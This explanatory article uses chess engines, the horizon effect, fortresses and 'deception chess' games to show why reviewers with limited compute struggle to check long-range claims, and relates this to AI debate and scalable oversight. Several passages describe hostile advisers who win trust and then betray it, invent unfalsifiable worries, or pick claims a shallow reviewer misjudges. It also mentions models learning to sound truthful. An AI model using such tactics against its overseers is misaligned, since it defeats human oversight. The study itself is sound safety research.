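# Why long-range arguments are hard for AI reviewers with limited compute to refute

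## What a reviewer with a fixed budget can and cannot check

AI systems produce answers, plans and proofs faster than anyone can examine them, so much of the checking falls to reviewers with little time or computation for each item. These reviewers, which may be people, small language models or ordinary programs, can check a claim well when its consequences appear immediately, but often not when it concerns what will happen many steps later. A false claim about distant steps may pass because no reviewer had enough time or computation to follow it to the end.

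Chess illustrates the difference. Suppose an adviser warns a player that a move will lose their queen, the strongest piece, on the next turn. The player can test this by making the move on a spare board, looking for a reply that captures the queen, and checking whether they could take something of equal worth in return. A beginner can do this in a minute. Suppose the adviser then says that the player's pawn structure will lose the game in thirty moves. This may well be right, because pawns never move backwards and so a bad formation tends to last. But the player can't test it by checking a few replies, because both sides have many choices on each of those thirty moves and the claim is about what happens when both choose well.

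A reviewer is any person or program that must accept or reject a claim. Researchers who run debates between AI systems call the reviewer a judge, and proof theorists call it a verifier. The per-call budget is the most work a reviewer may do for one judgment. It can be measured in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), chess positions searched or questions asked. A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (false rejection). Both errors matter, because a reviewer could avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything.

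In chess, a line is a specific sequence of moves offered as what will happen. Its length is measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. Chess engines print a line beside the move they recommend, showing the best play they have found for both sides. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, treat the line as the part of an explanation that substantiates the recommendation, because it shows what the move leads to. In one explanation from their model, Black turns a pawn into a queen, White's king captures the new queen, Black's king captures a rook, and White's king steps away. Anyone who knows the rules can replay those four plies and see that Black has traded a pawn for a rook. The explanation also predicts that Black will eliminate two more white pawns and win with a rook and a pawn against a bare king. That prediction may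 be true, but the four plies don't show any of it.

A fabricated line is one offered in support of a claim by someone who has not checked it or knows that it fails. It looks the same on the page as any other line. A line can be fabricated without ill will, since a language model can write a fluent account of moves it has never searched. Bhaskar and colleagues stress that an explanation is only as good as the move it explains.

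The warning about the pawns is a different type of claim, a structural one, in which a lasting feature is expected to decide the outcome many moves later. No single line of moves proves such a claim, so the reviewer has nothing to replay. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), which maps recent chess research on people and machines, also separates calculating concrete continuations from planning over a longer horizon. Ciancarini and Pareschi caution that an explanation's plausibility does not show that it is correct. Strong players accept and reject structural claims all the time, but largely by recognizing patterns from earlier games, which a reviewer without that experience cannot imitate by following instructions.

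### Too little compute, too few facts, too little skill

Three different shortages can defeat a reviewer, and they call for different remedies.

A reviewer short of compute has the facts and knows the rules but cannot work through enough of the consequences. More calls help if the work splits into parts that each fit within one call. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a large language model over a number of rounds limited by fatigue. The person's reliability on each check depends on their effort, their expertise and the mental load of the check. In this model, a series of small checks can meet set targets for both false acceptance and false rejection when one large check with the same total effort cannot. Splitting the work helps only if each small check is light enough to make up for the added overhead.

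One example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the language model's argument is. If one of a thousand requirements is violated and the organizer has time for a hundred different checks, the conflict escapes nine times in ten. More checks would catch it more often, but they would also raise the risk of a false alarm. An organizer who wrongly sees a conflict in one check out of a hundred, and who rejects at the first failure, will pass a faultless schedule only about 37 percent of the time after a hundred checks. If the total effort stays the same, each check also gets less care as more are added. Long arguments pose the same problem,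 since a single bad step among hundreds of good ones can invalidate the conclusion. In chess, possible continuations multiply so quickly with depth that a few more calls let a reviewer look only slightly further ahead.

Some reviewers could judge well if they saw the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by having judges answer questions about a short story they had not read, relying on experts who had read it and could quote from it. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and one round could reveal at most 1.8 percent of that. Michael and colleagues note that with unlimited rounds, the experts could reveal the whole story and the judge's disadvantage would vanish. To keep time and attention scarce, they took 0.05 points off the judge's score for every extra round. Asking more questions helps only if the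 judge can trust the answers. In this experiment the software certified that quotations were verbatim. A judge who had only the experts' paraphrases could have asked many more questions without learning what the text actually said.

A reviewer cannot easily make up for a lack of skill by making more model calls. The LessWrong post *generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything, while Black can move the king around for the rest of the game. A person sees at once that it is a draw. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, rated White as clearly winning even after a deep search. A search that reached the end of the game would correct this error, so compute can substitute for understanding, but it takes an enormous amount.

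Asking the same reviewer the same question again mostly produces the same mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers people who judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and suggests that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may do better than one judge. This may help if the judges err in different ways, but it won't remove a bias that most of them share.

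Experimenters have sometimes withheld information from a judge as a stand-in for weaker reasoning. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 because few systems could then outthink people, and described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separate the two gaps in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In some of their tasks the judge can't see an article that the stronger models can, while in others it sees everything they see but reasons less well. They argue that experiments should ideally include gaps in ability as well as information. This matters especially for long-range claims, because a judge that does well once someone produces the right quotation may still be unable to follow a sixty-ply chess argument, even though it can see the whole board.

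### What it costs to assert a line and what it costs to refute one

An author can assert a line of chess play by choosing one plausible move per step until the line reaches the promised result, without considering the moves left out. Refuting the line takes more work. Suppose White gives up a piece, Black captures it, and White wins ten plies later. The refuter must first find the step that fails, which could be any of them. Black might do better to leave the piece alone, but to show that this holds, the refuter must answer everything White might try next. Meanwhile, the author can patch the line with a new continuation, again making one choice per step, and the refuter must search again.

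The notation that Irving and colleagues borrow from complexity theory makes the source of the extra work visible. A claim two steps deep has the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which reads: for the question *q* there is a statement *x* such that, whatever reply *y* the opponent makes, the judge *H* still finds in favor of *x*. A line displays one *x* and one *y*, while the claim is about every *y*. At this depth refutation is cheap for the judge, since a single *y* that makes *H* fail is enough. With further rounds, the force of *y* depends on the answers to it, then on the answers to those, and the judge can no longer see at a glance whether *y* worked.

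*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on feedback from AI judges, similarly distinguishes a critic's task of pointing to a localized logical error from the much harder task of deriving the correct solution independently and persuading a judge to adopt it.

Many false claims have short refutations, meaning evidence that settles the matter and that the reviewer can check within the per-call budget. One illegal move refutes a line of play, however long, and one double-booked room refutes the claim that a schedule has no conflicts. A single nontrivial divisor refutes the claim that a huge number is prime. Finding that divisor may take vast computation, but checking it takes one division, so a refutation can be short for the reviewer even when it was hard to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists tasks that are inherently easier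 to check than to solve. A sudoku, for instance, takes many attempts to solve, but a completed grid takes almost no effort to check. Whether refuting a claim takes more work than asserting it therefore depends on the claim.

An illegal move refutes the line that contains it, but the recommendation that the line was meant to support may still be sound. A reviewer can therefore fairly reject the argument without knowing whether the recommended move is good. Structural claims are even harder to refute, because whoever makes one can abandon a failed line and insist that the weakness will matter in some other way.

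### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems stronger than the supervisor. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system that uses far more. They require the method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy that the person who requested it lacks the knowledge to check. Michael and colleagues warn that if such people's ratings steer the model's training, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

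Debate is one proposed remedy. Two equally capable systems state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a weaker judge. One wins only if the other loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only the chain of objections that the debaters thought decisive, not a full comparison of the two places. The board game Go is a purer example. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays at superhuman strength. But if a second copy of AlphaZero answers the move and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. Because both players are strong, that one game is evidence about the many games they did not play.

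In consultancy, the usual comparison condition for debate, a single system argues for its answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced this setup. They gave the consultant the correct answer to defend half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and doubled the consultant's word limit so that judges could read as much as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a supervisor faces one unreliable expert alone.

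Debate rests on a premise that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This seems to conflict with how easy it is to fabricate lines of an argument. Debate tries to resolve the conflict by having an opponent as strong as the liar search for the flaw and bring the judge something small enough to check. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, for example, Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. Because Alice has committed herself to the *first* mistake, she cannot keep retreating to other steps, and the two of them can narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can follow. Irving and colleagues regard the premise as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It requires debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that the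 opponent cannot answer. It also fails if neither debater can find the flaw in the argument.

Length remains a problem even with honest, well-matched debaters. Irving and colleagues consider a debate limited to a hundred moves about a game in which the loser can hold out for longer than that. They let one debater, Alice, claim that the game will go on too long to resolve, then test the claim by having her play for delay while her opponent, Bob, plays for a quick win. If Bob wins within the hundred moves, he has shown that the game can end quickly. If he does not, the judge has good reason to believe that the game is too long for this debate to resolve, but still does not know who would win.

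## A chess engine allowed a fixed number of positions

The reviewer's problem is easy to measure in a chess engine, because the engine's budget for each call is a fixed number of positions. The rules of chess determine which moves are possible, so calculating how far ahead the engine can look with a given budget takes only arithmetic.

### How far a budget reaches

The simplest engine tries every legal move in the current position, every reply to each of those moves, and so on for a set number of plies. It then scores each final position with an evaluation function, a formula or neural network that estimates which side has the better position from features such as the remaining pieces, king safety and pawn structure. Scores are in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and positive numbers favor White. The engine then works backward from the final positions, keeping the highest score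 among the options when White is to move and the lowest when Black is to move. In the doctoral thesis *Research & Re-search*, Plaat (1996) explains that this works in practice because a position's score is usually related to the scores of the positions that follow it.

A plan wins only if White has a good answer to every reply Black could make, but a printed line shows only one reply per turn. Suppose Black always has 30 legal moves and White, moving first, claims to have a forced mate on the fourth move. Black replies three times before then, so White's full plan must cover 30³ = 27,000 different games, and the printed line shows one of them.

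Disproving the claim can take still more work. If White says only that a forced mate exists, without giving the plan, Black needs a defense against everything White might try over four turns, or 30⁴ = 810,000 games. This disproof is thirty times as large as the proof would be, because White has one more turn than Black.

Since the late 1950s, game-playing programs have used alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot change the result. Suppose a chess engine has found that White's first candidate move keeps the game level. The first reply it examines to the second candidate wins White's queen for nothing. The engine can drop the second candidate without examining Black's other replies, because Black can do at least that well.

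The saving is greatest if the engine happens to try the best move first at every turn. With *b* legal moves per turn and a depth of *d* plies, the number of final positions it must score is then

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1,

where the first pair of brackets rounds *d*/2 up and the second rounds it down. Plaat credits this minimal tree to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, who published their analysis in 1975, and derives it from two strategies. One guarantees White at least a certain score, and the other holds White to no more than that score. Each strategy picks a single move on its own side's turns and covers every move on the other side's, so only about half the plies multiply the work. The two strategies share one final position, the one that arises when both sides follow them, and the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice. The line that an engine prints beside its move is this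 shared game.

With 30 moves per turn, the numbers are as follows.

| Depth in plies | Final positions in the whole tree | Fewest that alpha-beta must score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.9 billion | 836,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 1,619,999 |
| 9 | 19.7 trillion | 25,109,999 |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 48,599,999 |

An engine allowed a million positions can finish depth 7 but not depth 8, and with ten million it can finish depth 8 but not depth 9. Every two extra plies multiply the number of positions by 30, so each ply multiplies it by about 5.5 on average, and a limit ten times as high adds about 1.35 plies. The adviser warned that a pawn structure would lose in thirty moves, which is 60 plies. At that depth the formula gives about 4 × 10⁴⁴ positions.

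Faster computers have done little to change this. Plaat considered a machine that scored a million positions a second and had to make 40 moves in two hours, which left 180 million positions for each move. With 35 legal moves per turn, it could search five or six plies without cutoffs, or ten with perfect cutoffs. The Stockfish team reports that version 18 of the engine searches over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. With perfect cutoffs, a machine 500 times as fast as Plaat's would search about three and a half plies deeper.

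The formula simplifies by assuming that every position offers the same number of moves and that no two move orders lead to the same position. Real engines store the positions they have seen and reuse the results, and Plaat showed that the minimum number of positions a search must examine in chess, checkers and Othello is significantly smaller than the formula gives. That number still grows exponentially with depth.

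### The horizon effect

An engine that stops searching at a fixed depth has no information about the next ply. This can do more harm than an ordinary gap in information, because the engine will favor any move that delays a loss beyond that depth. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, called this the horizon effect in 1973.

*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, gives a drastic example. Black is about to lose a rook to White's bishop but has enough pawns to win without the rook. A modern engine finds a forced mate in 14 moves after the right pawn advance. Many early programs instead pushed four pawns, one after another, into the bishop's path. The bishop took all four, which left the position drawn.

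A three-ply search is enough to reproduce the mistake. The program searches its own pawn push, the bishop's capture and one more move of its own. The rook would be lost on the fourth ply, so the search counts the loss of a pawn instead of a rook. Once the bishop has taken the pawn, the rook is in danger again, and the same calculation leads the program to give up the next pawn.

An obvious fix is to search further whenever the position is unsettled. *The horizon problem*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Vermont, calls this quiescence search, in which the engine continues past its normal depth until the position is quiet. Early programs did this by following captures. In an example from Berliner's thesis, retold by Friedel, this method misses a decisive move that isn't a capture. Black's pawns are about to trap a bishop, and the program, playing White, gives up a pawn in the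 center to gain time. After Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, no capture wins anything, so the program treats the bishop as safe. Black then traps it for good with a pawn advance, which the quiescence search never considers because it captures nothing. On its next turn, the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece, again to save the bishop.

Friedel also found that a human player could exploit the error. In one position from 1983, a black knight is stranded in the corner next to White's king. If White takes it, Black's king advances and Black wins. Friedel moved the king away instead. The CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, could then appear to save its knight, and it gave up two pawns over the next few moves to delay the capture, after which the game was a draw. Refusing the knight did not change who stood better, but it put the program in a position where its short search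 gave the wrong answer. Anyone who knows how far ahead a reviewer looks can try the same thing, whether the reviewer is a program or a person judging an adviser's suggested moves.

Engines can now handle these positions. When Friedel tried the rook example on a modern program running in a web browser, the program won easily with a thousandth of a second per move. Engines still have a horizon, but it is farther away, mainly because they choose which lines to skip.

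### Searching some branches less deeply

To get far past the depths in the table, engines search unpromising branches less deeply than promising ones. With the null-move heuristic, the engine supposes that the player to move passes. If a shallow search finds that the player would still stand so well that the opponent would never allow the position, the engine skips the full search. According to the Vermont notes, this fails in zugzwang, where every legal move does harm and passing would be better, so most engines turn the method off when few pieces remain. With late move reductions, the engine sorts the moves by how good they look and searches those near the end of the list less deeply. An engine that displays "depth 30" has therefore followed some lines further than 30 plies and abandoned many others long before.

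*Plaskett's puzzle* is an endgame study from the late 1970s in which such shortcuts delay the solution. White can force mate, but in the corrected version the mate lies 30 plies deep. *Chess AI* (2021) compared two leading engines on the puzzle and reports that Stockfish 14 found the solution only at nominal depth 37, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions. It needed the extra seven plies because it had searched the winning branch less deeply than the others. The shortcuts still saved far more searching than they added. Even if each side had only ten legal moves per turn, the alpha-beta formula would give 2 quadrillion positions at depth 30, about a million times as many as Stockfish examined.

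The other engine, Leela Chess Zero, had not found the solution after 60 million positions. When the experimenters played the first move for it, Leela found the rest within 5.5 million. Leela belongs to the family of engines that follow AlphaZero, which do not search to a fixed depth at all. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the rule by which AlphaZero decides where to look next. At each position it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

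*Q*(*a*) + *C* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average score of the positions the search has examined after *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that the neural network gave the move before any search. *N* is the number of visits to the position, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to the move, and *C* is a weight that grows slowly. The search visits a move more often if it has scored well or if the network gave it a high probability. A winning move that the network rates as unlikely, and that seems to lose material for the first dozen plies, therefore gets few visits. That would explain why Leela needed help with only the first move.

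Players have seen late move reductions keep an engine from finding the right move. In the 2018 forum thread *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*, Peter Martan reported that the engines Komodo and Houdini both failed to solve the puzzle in three minutes. With the reductions switched off, Komodo chose the correct first move by depth 7, but it still rated the position as about even, so it had not found the mate.

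Both results are old, and the number of positions that Stockfish 14 needed is a poor guide to what a current engine would need. The Stockfish team says that version 17 can analyze games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. Yet newer versions still have trouble with some positions, including some with very short solutions. A mate in three moves takes five plies, which alpha-beta can settle with 27,899 positions in the best case if there are 30 moves per turn. In a forum discussion, *SF 17 needs depth 25 to solve a three-mover*, Ajedrecista (2025) blamed heavy pruning for one such failure and added that the pruning usually helps in real games. In another thread, *Mate in 3*, Stockfish 17 took seven minutes to solve a position. A contributor gave the same position to Fruit 2.1, an old engine modified to search every move by brute force, and it found the mate in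 15 milliseconds, after 7,138 positions.

Progress in playing strength does not necessarily close these gaps. In September, the Stockfish team (2026) announced version 19, which gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. That month Uski, in *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, gave three versions of Stockfish ten seconds each on 600 positions with forced mates between 16 and 126 moves long. The older version 11 found 288 of the mates, version 18 found 268 and version 19 found 243. Huntsman, a program specialized in finding mates, found 443. This was one test on one computer, and Uski also noticed that version 19 solved some classic positions very quickly. But the stronger the version of Stockfish, the fewer mates it found. The Stockfish team measures progress by games between versions, and a shortcut that misses a rare long mate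 does little harm in those games if it saves time that the engine can use to find better moves in other positions.

When a reviewer's shortcuts make it miss the answer, adding a second reviewer with different shortcuts may help more than giving the first more time. Zahavy and colleagues tested a version of this by training a team of ten AlphaZero players and rewarding them for playing differently. On 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts had collected because engines found them hard, the team's main player solved 68.4 percent. When each player searched separately and a fixed rule chose which player's move to use, the team solved 77.6 percent. Part of that gain came from searching ten times. But on a different set of puzzles, varied players also did better than the main player did when it repeated its search the same number of times with different random choices.

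The team would have scored 84.2 percent on the hard set if a correct answer from any player had counted. Its actual score was lower because the rule for choosing among the players' answers sometimes passed over a correct one.

### Verdicts that change with depth

In the examples so far, the engine either found a particular move or missed it. A reviewer more often wants an assessment of the whole position, which can also depend on how many positions the engine may search.

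Chess960 is chess with the back-row pieces shuffled, which gives 960 possible starting positions. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, scored them all with Stockfish 17.1, then repeated the scoring at several search depths to see which positions most favored one side. At depth 10, the engine gave White an advantage of 5.89 pawns in one position, more than the value of a rook. The next two positions scored 3.41 and 2.19. The largest advantage fell to about 1.16 pawns at depth 15 and 0.81 at depth 30, and at depth 40 the leading positions clustered near 0.79. None of the top three positions at depth 10 remained in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. Position 333, which led at depth 30, fell to about half a pawn at depth 40.

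The average over all 960 positions was much more stable. At depth 30 it was a third of a pawn in White's favor, and Barthelemy found that such overall statistics held up as the depth changed. The extremes were unstable partly because a shallow search misjudges some positions more than others, and anyone looking for the highest score will tend to pick a position with a large error in White's favor. An advocate who can choose which claims to put before a shallow reviewer can likewise pick ones the reviewer misjudges in the advocate's favor. The reviewer's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on those claims.

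Shallow search also leads reviewers to reject correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked six language models to score chess positions and compared their answers with Stockfish's at depth 12. In one position Black is in check and has a single legal move. After that move, every white check loses the checking piece, and Black threatens mate in three ways. Stockfish put Black ahead by 6.37 pawns at depth 12, but found a forced mate in eight moves at depth 18. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat had both given scores that engines use only for a forced mate. Those scores look greatly exaggerated next to the depth-12 result but match the depth-18 one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the position even, which is wrong at either depth. Gemini and DeepSeek may have guessed rather than seen the mate, but a grader working at depth 12 would still have marked their correct answers wrong.

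Strong players have lost games by making the same mistake. Zahavy and colleagues repeat an account of the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, for which Vladimir Kramnik had prepared a sharp line with an engine that initially showed him winning. Kramnik's opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine calculate for longer and saw that his own mating attack would come first. Engines now solve that position easily.

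### Fortresses and the Penrose positions

In the examples so far, a deeper search eventually corrected the shallow one. Depth helps much less in a fortress, a position in which one side has extra pieces but cannot use them to break through. A deeper search keeps reaching positions where that side still has extra pieces but nothing decisive has happened, and the evaluation function keeps scoring them as winning.

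The best-known example comes from the mathematician Roger Penrose. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's king and four pawns. Black's king, queen and rooks are trapped behind blocked pawns, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops move on dark squares, and White's pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can never capture them. Nor can they attack White's king while it moves back and forth between two light squares. White can draw by doing this and not capturing the rooks, which would open a gap in the blocked pawns.

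This argument settles the game without any calculation. A search that relied on the rules alone would have to run for 100 plies, until the fifty-move rule ended the game because each side had made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Even with only four legal moves per turn, the alpha-beta formula gives about 2.5 × 10³⁰ positions. The general reason also makes a far smaller check possible. Three bishops can occupy the board's 32 dark squares in 4,960 ways. With the white king on either of its two squares and either side to move, that makes 19,840 positions at most. A program could confirm that Black has no move in any of them that leads outside the set. This check takes less computation than a seven-ply search, and it covers the rest of the game however long it lasts.

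Ordinary engines do not look for such reasons. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on them, and other fortresses. They counted a position as solved if the engine's final estimate was close enough to the true result. Stockfish 15 solved 42.3 percent with two minutes per position and 56.6 percent with twenty. With the same increase in time, the older Stockfish 8 improved only from 30.4 to 32.2 percent. AlphaZero solved 40.9 percent with a million simulated lines of play and 45.3 percent with a hundred million. Crystal, a relative of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, solved 54.5 percent in two minutes, nearly as many as Stockfish 15 solved in twenty.

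Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would solve 87 percent. All the engines scored lower because they overrate extra pieces. With so many draws in the set, a high score would not by itself prove that an engine can tell a fortress from a position that only looks like one.

AlphaZero's training results call for the same caution. A version with less training than the one above solved under 4 percent of the set. After the researchers let it practice against itself from these positions, without giving it the answers, it solved 96 percent. They then had it practice on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. It solved 88 percent of those, about what it would have scored by calling every position a draw. In a harder test, they held back one of Penrose's positions and all its variations, a group of 17 that included 15 draws. After practicing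 on everything else, AlphaZero solved 2 of the 17. Whatever it had learned from the other blocked positions did not carry over to a new kind of wall.

Current engines are probably better at this, but it is unclear by how much. The Stockfish team says that version 18, released in January 2026, detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". It gives no success rate, and its announcement of version 19 does not mention fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues cite 2021 tests of Leela by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which even the best network failed on some fortresses after a million simulations. Sometimes the search had barely explored the right move, and sometimes Leela chose the right move but misjudged the position. A user in the forum thread *Why is Stockfish unable to solve this relatively easy study?* describes the opposite problem, in a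 blocked position where White has a win that is obvious to people. At nominal depth 75, the user's engine was still moving its king back and forth. Leela seemed to solve that position, then failed on another study.

A general reason has to fit the position exactly, because a small change to the position can make it false. In the other of Penrose's two positions, Black has a knight and three bishops, White has only a king and pawns, and the game is a draw. Taking away a particular one of Black's bishops lets Black win even with one piece fewer, because that bishop was helping to shut in Black's own king, which can now escape. A reviewer who calls a position a "fortress" because the pawns are locked will accept both positions as draws. To tell them apart, the reviewer must check which pieces can still move and where they can go, which in these positions takes far less work than playing out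 the game.

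## Chess advisers who may be lying or inventing lines

A chess engine gives a wrong verdict when it stops searching too soon or skips a move that matters. An adviser who wants the player to lose can do more damage by recommending moves that the player is likely to misjudge. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed building such advisers to learn how people should treat advice from a far more capable AI whose aims they do not know.

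In the proposal, a person plays chess with help from an oracle, which the player can question but not inspect. A random draw decides whether the oracle tries to make the player win or lose. Either way, the oracle is far better at chess than the player and the opponent. The player knows the odds of the draw but not its result, and the odds are bad enough that always obeying the oracle would be worse than always ignoring it.

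Advice from a probable enemy can still be worth taking if the player has nothing better to go on. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of *N* doors and an oracle, possibly hostile, that tells the player which door to open. A player who guesses has a 1/*N* chance of finding the prize, while one who obeys finds it whenever the oracle is friendly, so obeying is better if the oracle is friendly with probability above 1/*N*. With ten doors and a 20 percent chance that the oracle is friendly, obeying doubles the player's chance of finding the prize. A chess player in a reasonable position has more to lose and needs some way to tell good advice from bad.

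A hostile oracle cannot recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it needs moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. If it recommends strong moves first to gain trust, the player may reach a position good enough to win without further help. A friendly oracle can also have trouble convincing the player, because the best move sometimes looks strange and a hostile oracle can say anything that a friendly one can.

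### Two games with lying advisers

In 2023 a small group tried a version of this with human advisers. The organizer, Zane, described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023). The player, Alex, played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the three advisers at about 1500 to 1600. A player 700 points stronger than the opponent should score about 98 percent. Alex's opponent was Komodo 12, a computer program that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Zane gave honest advice, while Aphyer and Adam Yedidia tried to make Alex lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest, but not whose.

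Alex won. For the first half of the game, the two liars mostly recommended good moves. Aphyer, one of the liars, had planned to earn Alex's trust and betray him later, but the computer gave away pawns in the opening and its position collapsed after move 25, before he could. Aphyer thought another fifteen moves would probably have been enough for the plan to work. At the end, Alex was 70 percent confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Alex had concentrated on judging the moves, not the people, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself.

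At move 21, the group debated whether White's queen should go to d3 or d5. Zane argued for d5, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer privately thought d5 was clearly best and wanted to keep Alex from playing it, so he told Alex that the queen could get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot to help Black. He later described this as "fomenting random unfalsifiable worries". Alex moved the queen to d3.

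When the players checked the game with an engine, they found that the worry Aphyer had invented was justified. Once the queen was on d5, Black's bishop could have given check and then moved to d4, blocking the file the queen had come along. Aphyer had talked Alex out of a move that might have lost the game.

Aphyer had no basis for warning that the queen could be trapped, but the danger was real. The warning was hard to test because Aphyer named no moves for Alex to replay. To dismiss it safely, Alex would have had to show that none of Black's replies trapped the queen. The bishop maneuver that traps it takes only four plies, counting the queen's own move. Three stronger players had missed this line even though it was short, because nobody had looked at the right reply.

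Honest advice had the same weakness. At move 17 Adam suggested a pawn advance, which became White's first big mistake. Zane had checked two of Black's replies and found that White did well after both, but he missed the one Black played. At move 30 Zane proposed a pawn sacrifice that he thought would lead to a simple win, and everyone was suspicious of it. He wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back moves that look suspicious, even when they seem right. Miller and colleagues had foreseen this problem for the friendly oracle.

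The second game went worse for the player. Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played Black against Komodo 10, a slightly weaker program. He had one honest adviser, Conor Bekaert, and two dishonest ones, Blake Young and Henri Lemoine, all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. At move 22 Blake suggested that Max use his knight to take a rook in the corner. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the group was running out of time and Max took the rook at once. White's queen then captured Max's queen, and his game was almost certainly lost.

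That refutation was one ply long, and Max could have found it by asking which of his pieces White could take next. Even a refutation this short is of no use to a reviewer who has no time to look for it. After losing the game, Max was sure that Blake had lied, and when he learned that there had been two liars, he correctly named Henri as the other with 90 percent confidence. Alex, by contrast, had won while trusting a liar.

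Zane noticed that the advisers in the second game could hardly discuss lines longer than a move or two with Max. They talked about general strategy instead, which made it harder for Conor to show why his suggestions were better than the others. Max also misread the notation and once moved the wrong pawn. One reader of the account objected to treating these mistakes as a flaw in the experiment, since people who supervise AI systems will also be confused about basic things. Another replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest.

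Nobody tested this by having the same player play a game with three honest advisers. One win in two games gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 99 percent for the true chance of winning. The two games also differed in the player's skill, the opponent and the advisers.

### Richard Willis's written debates

Richard Willis wrote two chess debates of his own, aimed at players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com, and invited readers to judge them without an engine.

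In the first debate, the honest adviser, A, told Black to move the queen to c5, while adviser B told Black to trade queens on b5. Willis considered A's move stronger but conceded that B's also left Black slightly better, so the position was a poor test. Of the five readers who answered, three preferred the trade, including a player rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation. One of the two who chose correctly had guessed that A's less natural move came from an engine. If all five had chosen at random, there would have been a 50% chance of two or fewer being correct.

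The readers' reasons are more informative than their score. One reader, rated about 1400, distrusted B for assuming that White would recapture with a pawn and not mentioning the knight. The reader was right by luck, because Willis had left out the knight's capture only to keep the text short. Another reader, rated about 1450, distrusted A, the honest adviser, for never mentioning a bishop move that the reader had found and that an engine later rated as best. Honest and dishonest advisers both leave out replies because nobody can list them all, so a missing reply is worth examining but is poor evidence about who is lying.

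The second of these readers spent 20 to 25 minutes on the debate, much of it checking A's argument. By the time A seemed suspicious, the reader was too tired to examine B as closely. The reader suspected that they might have distrusted B in the same way if they had started with B. When a reviewer's budget is small enough, the order in which it reads two arguments can determine which one it rejects.

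Willis let readers question the advisers in the other debate. White could move the pawn at the right edge of the board one square, to h3, or two squares, to h4. Adviser C recommended h3 and a slow build-up, while Adviser D recommended h4 so that White could attack on the next turn. Willis answered for both, and neither adviser commented on the other's answers. He later reported that the engine evaluated h3 at about +2 pawns for White and h4 at about −2, so D was the liar.

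One reader questioned both advisers at length, asking what would happen if Black answered h4 by moving a knight to e4 or by taking the pawn with the queen. D had an answer each time. The reader also claimed to trust neither adviser and asked each to compare two other moves, but Willis, who was playing both advisers, recognized the bluff. The reader chose h4, with about 75 percent confidence that D was honest.

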